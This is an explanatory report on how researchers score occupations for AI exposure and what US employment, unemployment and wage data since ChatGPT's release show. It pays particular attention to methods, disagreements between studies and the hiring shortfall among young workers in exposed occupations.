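# Job and Wage Growth in AI-Exposed and Less-Exposed Occupations Since ChatGPT

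## Scoring occupations for AI exposure and choosing the data

Economists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects employment usually start by ranking occupations by AI exposure. Some exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and others measure how much of that work people already use AI for. Economists then compare job and wage growth in more and less exposed occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, to see whether employers have begun to hire or pay differently where AI can do more of the work. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to produce text. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. A tool that does part of a job may replace some workers, or it may make each worker productive enough that employers want more of them, so a high score does not mean that jobs will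 disappear.

### The basic comparison

Suppose employment in a group of exposed occupations rose from 100 in November 2022 to 103 today, while employment in less exposed occupations rose from 100 to 108. The relative gap is 3 percent minus 8 percent, or minus 5 percentage points. The kept-pace shortfall is about 4.6 percent, which is how far 103 falls below the 108 the exposed group would have reached if it had grown as fast as the other. Neither number is a count of lost jobs, and both groups grew in this example. The arithmetic for wages is the same, with average pay in place of headcount.

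Subtracting one group's growth from the other's removes whatever affected both groups equally. It removes the effect of a boom that adds 2 percent to employment everywhere, but it also removes any effect of AI that reaches every occupation equally. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) accept this limit in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic. If unemployment rose in parallel for all workers, they would not attribute the rise to AI. The gap in growth can also exaggerate job losses. If five of every hundred exposed workers moved into a less exposed group of the same size, employment would fall 5 percent in the exposed group and rise 5 percent in the other, creating a gap of 10 percentage points with nobody out of work.

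The base date matters because the two groups were already following different trends before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among less exposed workers, who more often work in person, so a comparison that started in mid-2020 would count their rehiring as fast growth. A comparison that started at the height of post-pandemic office hiring would also make the less exposed group look better, because it would measure exposed occupations from a peak. Starting in November 2022 leaves researchers less room to pick a convenient month, because an outside event set the date. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that exposed occupations had by then returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others. Still, few employers reorganised their work in the month ChatGPT came out, and a gap that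 appears from that date may have begun earlier. Economists check for such an earlier difference in growth, called a pre-trend, by plotting the gap for the years before the event.

The occupational score is a stand-in for actual AI use, so a bookkeeper whose employer forbids AI gets the same score as one who uses it all day. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not would seem more direct, but the federal surveys that ask about adoption mostly pose yes-or-no questions. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) points out that the answers are not linked to what happened to the firms' workers. Adopting firms also differ from others in ways that affect hiring.

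### From a list of tasks to a score

Nearly all the scores start from O*NET, a US government database that describes the work done in around 800 occupations. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) traces its layers from 41 broad work activities down to about 20,000 specific tasks. To score an occupation, a researcher rates what AI can do with each of its listed tasks and averages the ratings. The researcher then matches the occupation's code to the codes in an employment dataset and ranks the occupations, often into exposure quintiles, which are five groups from least to most exposed.

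The most widely used ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023). A task is rated 1 if an LLM alone could cut the time it takes by at least half. It is rated 0.5 if the same saving would require additional software built around the LLM, for instance to retrieve information or process images, and 0 if neither would achieve it. An occupation's score is the average of its task ratings. For example, a hypothetical occupation with four tasks rated 1, four rated 0.5 and two rated 0 would score (4 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.6.

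That figure gives all ten tasks equal weight. If the two tasks that AI cannot speed up fill half the working week, and the other eight share the remaining half equally, the time-weighted score falls to 0.375. Massenkoff and McCrory weight tasks by the time workers spend on them. Vasilauskas and Horrigan, in the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025), instead use the importance and intensity of 16 activities susceptible to AI. They adapted a framework from the Pew Research Center, whose analysts used their own judgment to sort O*NET's 41 work activities into 16 with high exposure, 16 with medium and nine with low.

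An average score also doesn't show how exposure is spread across an occupation's tasks, so two occupations that both score 0.6 could fare quite differently. Economists disagree about how much this matters. In a model that Massenkoff and McCrory take from Gans and Goldfarb, a job depends on every one of its tasks, and employment may not respond until AI has reached all of them. Other work that Massenkoff and McCrory cite finds that higher average exposure lowers demand for labor, but that concentration of exposure in a few tasks can offset this, presumably because workers turn to the rest of the job.

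The ratings are judgments, often made by an LLM. The Stanford study uses ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* cautions that the quality of any score depends on methodological choices such as how the researcher divides a job into tasks and whether a chatbot is assessing its own abilities. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues also date from early 2023 and assumed an LLM that could take in only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing of recent events, a description that no longer fits any leading model.

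### Scores from observed usage

Researchers can check these judgments against records of what people ask AI systems to do. The most widely used is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic builds from anonymised conversations with its model Claude. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), a classifier converts both the conversations and the O*NET task descriptions into numerical form and assigns each conversation to the closest task. Adding up the conversations by occupation gives each occupation's share of total use.

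The index also distinguishes automation, in which the AI does a task for the worker, such as writing a report, from complementary use, which Anthropic calls "augmentation", in which the AI helps the worker do the task, such as by criticizing a draft. The distinction matters for comparing job growth because automation is more likely to reduce employment. However, a conversation shows only how a person used the AI, not what their employer did afterwards.

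Massenkoff and McCrory combined the two approaches in March 2026 in a measure called observed exposure. They count a task only if an LLM could in theory speed it up and Claude's usage records show enough work-related use for it. Fully automated use gets full weight and complementary use gets half. They then average across tasks, weighting each by the time spent on it. In the invented ten-task occupation, suppose only four of the eight feasible tasks show enough use, two of them automated and two complementary. With equal time on each task, observed exposure is (2 + 1)/10, or 0.3, half the theoretical score.

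Actual gaps are about that large or larger. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of the work is exposed to LLMs by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, but Claude's observed coverage is 33 percent. One task rated fully exposed, authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, had not appeared in Claude's usage data. Legal constraints, the need for human checks, and slow adoption can all keep a feasible task out of the data.

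Microsoft researchers built a third usage measure, the AI applicability score. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues used an LLM to classify 200,000 anonymised Bing Copilot conversations by the O*NET work activities that the AI assisted with or performed. These activities are broader than the individual tasks used in Anthropic's index. The score also accounts for how successfully the AI did the work. Gathering, writing and communicating information ranked highest, and because most occupations involve some of this, the scores are spread across many sectors.

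All these measures depend on who uses the product. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations generate 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, about nine times their 3.4 percent share of US employment. Food preparation workers generate 0.7 percent of conversations but make up 8.8 percent of employment. Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure from different sets of conversations while keeping the employment data and statistical method the same. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower after 2022 using the earliest consumer records, and 0.22 points lower using the latest. When they used business customers' records instead, higher exposure was associated with higher employment.

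To correct for this, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by its degree of overrepresentation. For the Anthropic-based measure, this shrank the estimated employment effect by 93 percent and left it indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users look more like the workforce, the effect shrank by 42 percent and remained statistically significant. The correction probably removes some real information along with the bias, since programmers do use AI more than cooks do. It also cannot fix skew in which tasks people within an occupation bring to the tool. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range. They also note that workers displaced by AI stop appearing in the conversations, so the records, however they are reweighted, capture the replacement of workers less well than help for those still employed.

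### The government's categories, and where measures disagree

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) gave researchers an official classification. The Bureau used five outside sources, three that estimate what AI could do in theory and two based on observed activity on Claude and Copilot. It converted their scores to percentile ranks to put them on one scale, then sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The ranks show which occupations are more exposed than others, but not how much of any job AI can do. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, 206 detailed occupations fall in the top category. The categories do not separate automation from complementary use, and the Bureau warns against reading them as forecasts. For example, customer service representatives and web developers both rank very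 high, but the Bureau expects employment to fall 5 percent for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for web developers by 2035.

The measures agree that customer service representatives are highly exposed. They rank second on observed exposure, after computer programmers, whose tasks are 75 percent covered. Broady notes in a presentation for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that customer service also ranks high on Microsoft's score. The measures agree less on clerical work. A Brookings review of the research notes that several clerical and office administration occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current usage. Data entry keyers are an exception, with 67 percent of their work covered on Massenkoff and McCrory's measure. Many office clerks will therefore be in the exposed group in a study that sorts occupations by potential exposure, but may be in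 the comparison group in one that sorts by usage.

Studies appear to disagree about how closely theoretical exposure matches actual AI use. Massenkoff and McCrory call the two highly correlated, because 97 percent of the use they observed fell on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated feasible. Brookings' earlier *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found little correlation between Claude usage and job exposure. They can both be right, because people rarely use AI for tasks rated infeasible but also hardly use it for a great many feasible ones. High theoretical exposure in an occupation is therefore a poor guide to how much its workers use Claude.

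In *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, ran its tests on five measures from four papers, and its broad conclusions held across all five. But given the reversals that Yin and Ogut found, a result from a single usage measure deserves less trust than one that holds across several measures.

### Choosing the employment data

No single US dataset is recent, large, and detailed on age, occupation and pay. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The American Community Survey (ACS) is a much larger household survey published yearly, and Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) is a government survey of employers. The Stanford study uses the ADP sample, which comes from firms that use the payroll company ADP.

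| Source | Timing | Size | Age | Occupation | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Monthly | About 60,000 households | Yes | Nearly 500 occupations | Self-reported, for part of the sample |
| ACS | Yearly | Over a million people a year | Yes | Detailed | Income over the past 12 months |
| OEWS | Yearly, about six months late | About 1.1 million establishments over three years | No | Detailed | Reported by employers |
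| ADP sample | Monthly | 3.5 to 5 million workers | Yes | From job titles | From payroll |
| Job postings | Up to daily | Large, varies by vendor | No | From advertisements | Advertised ranges, where given |
| Online profiles | Continuous | Millions of profiles | Usually inferred | From self-written titles | Rarely |

The CPS is timely and represents the whole population, including people without work, but its samples for individual occupations are small. Suppose a month's sample contains 50 workers in their early twenties in one occupation. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 7, or 14 percent, and the change between two such months by about 20 percent, so a real fall of 20 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pooling months reduces this noise but makes the estimates less timely. Pew combined 12 monthly files for its annual estimates. Estimates for broad groups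 are more precise. Massenkoff and McCrory, who found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, estimate that they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. The CPS also can't link young people seeking a first job to an occupation, because it classifies unemployed people by their previous one.

The ACS has the sample size that the CPS lacks. Yin and Ogut's panel for 2015 to 2024 has 13.1 million observations. But the survey asks about income over the previous 12 months, so it cannot show when within a year pay changed, and a worker who switched occupations may have earned much of that income in the old one. OEWS gets wages from employers, who know what they pay. According to *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, on the directory site Empirical Economics of AI, the data include detailed occupation codes down to the metropolitan level. OEWS has no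 information on workers' ages and leaves out independent contractors, and because it pools several years of responses, it can blur sudden changes.

Payroll records largely avoid the problem of small samples. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues were able to publish figures through June, broken down by age and occupation together. But the firms that use ADP are not a random sample, and the data overrepresent exposed occupations. The study also includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it leaves out hiring at new companies and job losses at failed ones. Job titles are missing for roughly 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers fill them in from the same worker's other records where possible.

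Job postings appear sooner than any of these, since employers advertise before they hire, but some advertised jobs are never filled. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which between 18 and 22 percent of online listings were "ghost" postings, for positions the company never meant to fill. If AI makes advertisements easier to write, as research cited in the Stanford study suggests, employers may post more jobs that they have little intention of filling, which would raise the number of postings per hire even if demand for workers stayed the same. Postings also miss jobs filled by referral or promotion, and the firms that sell the data seldom disclose how they clean it. Online profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, track individuals from one job to the next, which postings cannot do. But people write their own profiles and may be slow to update them after losing a job. Professionals are also more likely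 than kitchen staff to have a profile, so the data include relatively few workers in less-exposed occupations for comparison.

The Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics data, federal wage records linked across employers, would solve several of these problems. They track workers' earnings through job changes and are available within four to six months. But they record industry and not occupation, so researchers have to score whole industries for exposure, which puts a hospital's programmers in the same category as its nurses.

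## Comparing jobs and pay across the whole workforce

### The mix of occupations

If employers were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, exposed occupations would be shrinking as a share of all jobs, and the mix of occupations would be changing unusually fast. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee looked for such a change in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale University. They used a dissimilarity index, which adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, whether up or down, and halves the total. If the shares of three occupations go from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 45, 30 and 25 percent, the changes add up to 10 points and the index is 5 points. To restore the original mix, 5 percent of workers would have to change occupation.

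Researchers in a Yale Budget Lab study compared the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster after ChatGPT's release, but the difference was not large. According to the researchers' summary in Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), it also "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce". That timing counts against AI as the original cause, though AI could still have prolonged a shift that something else began.

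The index registers any change in the job mix, whatever the cause, so the researchers also tested exposure directly. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed largely steady. If AI were putting many people out of work, a growing share of the unemployed would come from exposed occupations, but this had not happened. The Budget Lab's update of October 14, 2026 reached the same conclusion a year later, finding no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

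These tests are good at ruling out a large upheaval but could miss a smaller effect. If occupations that employ 4 percent of workers lost a tenth of their jobs, the index would rise by only about 0.4 points. It would not change if accounting firms stopped hiring juniors and took on the same number of experienced accountants. The test of unemployed people also leaves out those who have never had a job. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that people without an exposure score, nearly all of them new to the labor force, account for about 0.2 of the 0.7 percentage points by which US unemployment rose between November 2022 and May 2026.

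### Unemployment and hiring

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, which broadly agrees with the Yale study. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) had found in August 2025 that unemployment was rising among the most exposed fifth of workers, but faster among the least exposed.

Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reached a different result with CPS data through May 2026. They ranked occupations by the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and looked separately at those with at least 75 percent of their tasks exposed. This group includes software developers, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers, and makes up 4 percent of the labor force. Its unemployment rate rose 1.4 percentage points after the end of 2022, compared with 0.4 points for workers with less than half their tasks exposed. In a slowdown,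 unemployment usually rises more in less exposed occupations, so Ahn and Carollo doubt that general economic weakness explains the difference.

The size of the groups accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Ahn and Carollo also defined a broader group, about a quarter of the labor force, who work in occupations with above-average exposure and in industries where employers often ask for AI skills in job advertisements. Unemployment in this group rose by slightly less than 1 percentage point, compared with 0.4 points for workers low on both measures. Massenkoff and McCrory could detect only differences of about 1 point or more, so they would probably have missed this gap. The Yale study would have missed even the larger rise in the narrow group, because a 1.4-point increase in unemployment among 4 percent of workers lowers their share of total employment by less than 0.1 points.

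Most of the rise came from slower hiring. Unemployed people from highly exposed jobs became less likely to find work, while the rate of job loss changed little. Exposed workers also changed employers less often. From around 2025, workers in the most exposed group increasingly reported that their duties had changed within the same job, which suggests that firms were reorganizing work as well as hiring less.

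Ahn and Carollo estimate that these changes have raised the natural rate of unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points since the introduction of LLMs. The natural rate is the unemployment rate when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump. It depends on how often workers lose and find jobs. If a fraction *s* of employed people lose their jobs each month and a fraction *f* of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*). For workers high on both exposure and adoption, those rates have averaged 0.7 percent and 22.9 percent since 2012, which implies unemployment of about 3.0 percent. If their job-finding rate fell permanently to 20 percent, their unemployment rate would rise to 3.4 percent even if their job-loss rate stayed the same. These workers are about a quarter of the labor force, so that would add 0.1 percentage points to the national rate.

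Ahn and Carollo made their estimate by separating the long-run trend in each group's rates from the business cycle. They also built a theoretical model in which unemployment rises as job-finding chances become more unequal between workers. The model gave a slightly smaller increase of 0.1 to 0.15 points. In a labor force of roughly 170 million, 0.2 points is about 340,000 people. Ahn and Carollo stress that the estimate is uncertain, and three and a half years is a short time to tell a lasting trend from a long spell of cautious hiring. Job-finding among highly exposed workers in AI-adopting industries began to recover in the first half of 2026, so some of the weakness may be temporary.

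### Goldman Sachs's estimates

In July 2025, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs saw no significant effect of AI on most labor market outcomes, Lichtenberg reported in *How much is AI really replacing jobs?* (2025) for the business magazine Fortune. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), published that August, found no significant correlation between AI exposure and measures including job growth, unemployment, layoffs, hours and hourly earnings. The exceptions were a few industries, including call centers and graphic design, where employment growth had fallen below trend. In December 2025 Goldman still found no relationship across the whole economy, Fortune (2025) reported, although companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had sharply reduced their job openings.

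By April 2026 Goldman estimated that AI had reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. The economist Elsie Peng had updated the data and changed the method. Ordinary exposure scores do not distinguish occupations where AI replaces workers from those where it helps them, so losses in one group can hide gains in the other. Peng therefore combined Goldman's score with an index by International Monetary Fund economists that measures how much a job still needs human judgment, physical presence or interpersonal skills. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) compares customer service representatives with interior designers. Both are exposed, but AI is more likely to complement designers because their work is less structured and they have to visit sites.

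Peng estimated the two effects separately, finding a loss of 25,000 jobs a month from substitution and a gain of 9,000 from complementary use, Lichtenberg reported in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (2026). Peng inferred both figures from a regression, a statistical estimate of how employment growth varies with the scores, rather than from a count of actual jobs. For example, suppose a regression associates an occupation's substitution score with growth that is 0.5 percentage points slower per year. If the occupation employs 1.2 million people, that amounts to 6,000 fewer jobs a year, or 500 a month. Adding up such figures across occupations gives a national total.

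This step turns a relative gap into a number of jobs, so it can overstate the loss when displaced workers move into less exposed occupations. Peng also expects the true effect to be smaller, because the estimate does not fully capture hiring to build data centers or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. Even if the estimate is right, 16,000 jobs a month adds up to about 0.1 percent of US employment over a year. The losses and gains behind that figure would move Yale's dissimilarity index by less than 0.2 points a year, so both sets of findings could be correct.

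Goldman lowered its estimate of the drag to about 11,000 jobs a month in an update that Lichtenberg covered on June 1 in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (2026). The estimate fell because data center construction was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month, not because office work had recovered. If Goldman subtracted all of those construction jobs, the drag in other industries would have been about 20,000 a month, more than in April. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads Goldman's global economics team, has since given a range of 10,000 to 15,000 on the bank's podcast, according to the Miami Herald.

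In August 2026 Goldman extended the comparison to other countries. City AM's *Goldman: Junior white-collar workers squeezed hardest by AI hiring slump* reports that, across more than 800 occupations, Goldman associated 10 percent exposure with headcount growth only 0.1 percentage points slower per year in the United States, France and Canada. If the relationship is proportional, an occupation 50 points more exposed than another would fall about 2 percent behind it in headcount over four years. Some industries had much larger shortfalls. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) reports call center employment 39 percent below trend in the United States, 33 percent below in Canada and 27 percent below in Germany.

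A shortfall from trend is weaker evidence than a gap between occupations, because it includes the effects of anything that has made an industry depart from its own past, not only AI. The same problem affects a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have predicted (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. For comparison, a year at Goldman's April rate comes to about 190,000 jobs.

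Goldman's December 2026 update departs more clearly from its mid-2025 view. Across industries, higher AI adoption now goes with weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and with higher unemployment, and the bank calls the relationship statistically significant. The update also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers left unfilled when someone quit. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives no new monthly estimate from the update and still cites the June estimate of 11,000.

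Growth since ChatGPT may also be a poor guide to what will happen in a recession. In October 2026 Briggs found that automation had displaced few workers when the economy was healthy and many more when it slowed. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during expansions but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterward. Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that Briggs forecasts AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers. So far employers have mostly held back on hiring. In September 2026 they hired at a monthly rate of 3.4 percent and laid off only 1 percent of workers, according to the Labor Department figures in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

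### Why studies of pay disagree

Weaker demand for exposed workers should eventually slow their pay growth too. Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, report in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that it already has. They used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to divide 321 occupations into more and less exposed groups, then compared how pay in the two groups changed between 2015 and 2025. They report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

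The 6.7 percent appears to refer to the level of pay, not its growth rate. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, which is about $4,800 each, or 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary. If annual raises had shrunk by 6.7 percent, say from 3 percent to 2.8 percent, the loss would be far smaller. Their breakdown by type of worker, with a decline of 24.3 percent for service workers and none for top earners, is harder to believe. People seldom use Claude for service work, so the estimate for them probably depends on a few unusual occupations. The study also relies on one company's usage records, which have the weaknesses that Yin and Ogut found in such measures.

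Ahn and Carollo find that pay still grows faster in exposed occupations. They followed individuals in the CPS and measured the change in each person's hourly pay over 12 months, adjusting for age, sex, education, industry and the state of the job market. Before LLMs, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with annual pay growth that was about 0.8 percentage points faster. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.4 points. Goldman's August 2025 tests found no significant relationship between exposure and earnings growth, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted mainly through employment, not pay. The asset manager Vanguard and J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas have also reported pay growing at least as fast in exposed work as elsewhere.

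The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ahn and Carollo find that exposed workers are getting larger raises than others, but that this advantage is shrinking. Edlich and Slok measure only the change in relative pay, and on that measure both studies point to a deterioration since LLMs arrived. The sizes still differ, because a raise advantage that is 0.4 points smaller in each of three years adds up to 1.2 points, well short of 6.7 percent unless the occupations being compared are very far apart in exposure.

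The choice of base year can widen or reverse the gap between exposed and less-exposed occupations. Employers raised pay quickly in low-paid, in-person jobs as the economy reopened after the pandemic, so exposed occupations look worse in a comparison that starts in 2019 than in one that starts after those raises. Comparing industries instead of occupations can also change the result. If a software company replaces support staff with highly paid engineers, average pay in its industry rises, even if neither occupation gets a raise.

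Economic theory doesn't give a single prediction either. Ahn and Carollo cite work by Autor and Thompson in which the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people can do the job. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls. An exposure score that counts both kinds of task equally would group together occupations whose pay is moving in opposite directions.

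Researchers who need yearly pay for hundreds of occupations often use OEWS. Each release pools three years of responses, so consecutive releases share about two-thirds of their data. Suppose pay in an occupation suddenly fell 6 percent relative to others and stayed there. Leaving aside any adjustments to the older responses, the first release with a full year of new data would show a fall of about 2 percent, the second about 4 percent, and the third the full 6 percent. A study that ended too early would underestimate the drop. Comparing releases three years apart avoids the overlap, but few such comparisons are possible for the period since ChatGPT came out.

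Average pay can also rise because employers hire fewer junior workers. If a firm has ten juniors earning $50,000 and ten seniors earning $100,000, its average pay is $75,000. If four juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises 8 percent to $81,250, although nobody has had a raise. Since slower hiring is the main change that Ahn and Carollo find in exposed jobs, this effect could make pay growth there look stronger than it is. They avoid the problem by following the same people over time, but that method leaves out anyone who was not employed at both dates, including new graduates still looking for a first job.

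Some of the lost pay may therefore show up outside the exposed occupations. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper that the US Census Bureau published in September, compares college graduates by how exposed their majors are to AI. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial earnings fell 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors, and employment fell 5 percentage points. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the pay figures for programmers and instead lowers the average for shop workers.

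## Comparing young workers in more and less exposed occupations

Studies of the whole workforce can easily miss employers that keep experienced staff but stop hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this pattern in ADP's payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in August 2025. Their August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026.

### The Stanford payroll study

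The sample consists of full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the workers into six age groups, from 22 to 25 up to 50 and over, and sort occupations into quintiles using exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The quintiles contain similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. The most exposed quintile accounted for 38 percent of employment in November 2022 and the least exposed for 6 percent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard, which tracks the results.

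Across all ages, employment in the sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. It grew about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile, so there is no sign of economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

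Only about half of the 21-point relative gap comes from falling employment in the more exposed occupations. The rest comes from growth in less exposed occupations, which may have hired some young people whom exposed occupations would otherwise have hired. The two most exposed quintiles employed about 57 percent of these young workers at the start, so their decline lowered the age group's total employment by about 6 percent, while growth in other occupations raised it by about 4 percent. Total employment therefore fell about 2 percent at ages 22 to 25, while it grew in every older group, by as much as 11 percent at ages 35 to 40.

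These figures measure the size of an age group, not what happened to particular people. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out had turned 26 by June 2026, so employers had to keep hiring to maintain the group's size. Suppose a firm has 100 workers in this age group, and each year 40 percent of the group turns 26 or leaves. If the firm hires 36 replacements a year instead of 40, the group shrinks by 4 percent in the first year and by nearly 8 percent over three years, even if no one is laid off.

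Experienced workers show no comparable employment gap between more and less exposed occupations. In a sample of firms with records since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed quintile. The gap was 5 points at ages 26 to 30, which could be due to chance, and close to zero from age 35. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with records since 2021, the gap at ages 26 to 30 was 7 points and statistically significant. The gap therefore seems to shrink gradually with age rather than disappear after 25.

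About 30 percent of occupations in the most exposed quintile employed more young workers in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed quintile. The number of young software developers and customer service representatives fell substantially, while the number of young home health aides rose.

### Why the headline figure changed

The study's headline figure was 13 percent in August 2025, 16 percent in the November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and is now 19 percent. The latest figure is not comparable with the first two, which came from a regression that compared young workers in different exposure quintiles within the same firm. The 19 percent is the simple kept-pace shortfall, which does not adjust for which firms people work at. That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. It grew by a little under half a percentage point a month up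 to then and at a similar or slightly slower pace afterward, although AI models improved a great deal in the second period.

A within-firm estimate compares, for example, an insurer's young claims clerks with its young maintenance workers. If high interest rates make the insurer cut all its staff by a tenth, both groups shrink equally and the cut doesn't affect the estimate. The simple measure would count the cut as part of the gap if firms making such cuts employed mostly exposed workers. But the within-firm method can also remove a real effect of AI. If a translation agency loses business to AI and cuts all its staff by the same proportion, the estimate leaves out those job losses.

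The within-firm result is weaker in the 2026 revision, for which Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing codes. Under the original version's rules for selecting firms, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile is now down about 5 percent relative to the least exposed, which is less than half the original estimate and not statistically significant. For the second most exposed quintile, the fall is about 12 percent and remains significant. With looser selection rules, the two figures are about 7 and 11 percent, both significant.

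Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledge that these estimates now depend more on how they set up the analysis. They prefer the simple shortfall because it requires no modeling choices. It is easier to understand, but switching to it also replaced a headline estimate that had weakened with one that had grown.

### Hiring, automation and pay

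The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that did not employ them the month before, and a departure when a worker disappears from one. Since 2022, both rates have fallen across ages and exposure levels. Among young workers, the hiring rate fell more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while the departure rate fell at least as much. A wave of layoffs would have raised the departure rate.

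Job advertisements give some support. Irwin and Brown report that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US looked at the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026. They found that it was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021 in industries with widespread AI use, but had hardly changed across the broader economy.

The employment declines are largest where people use Claude to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues jointly examined how much people use Claude for each occupation's tasks, how much of that use is automation, and how much is complementary. A one-standard-deviation increase in the automation share went with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25. The association weakened steadily with age, to less than 1 point among workers over 50. More complementary use went with slightly faster growth for workers over 40 and had no clear relationship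 with growth for the youngest. Later records of Claude conversations gave similar results. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, though it relies on data from one company's users, which have the skew that Yin and Ogut documented.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. To test this, the researchers had an LLM score 7,514 job titles for how much the work relies on each kind. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. The codified knowledge scores are strongly correlated with the share of workers who have degrees, so this result doesn't separate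 the effect of AI from the effects of other changes on graduates.

The decline is also steeper where people use AI more. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell about 19 percent in the states with the highest use of Claude relative to their labor force. By region, it fell about 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South. States with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology firms, which had other reasons to slow their hiring.

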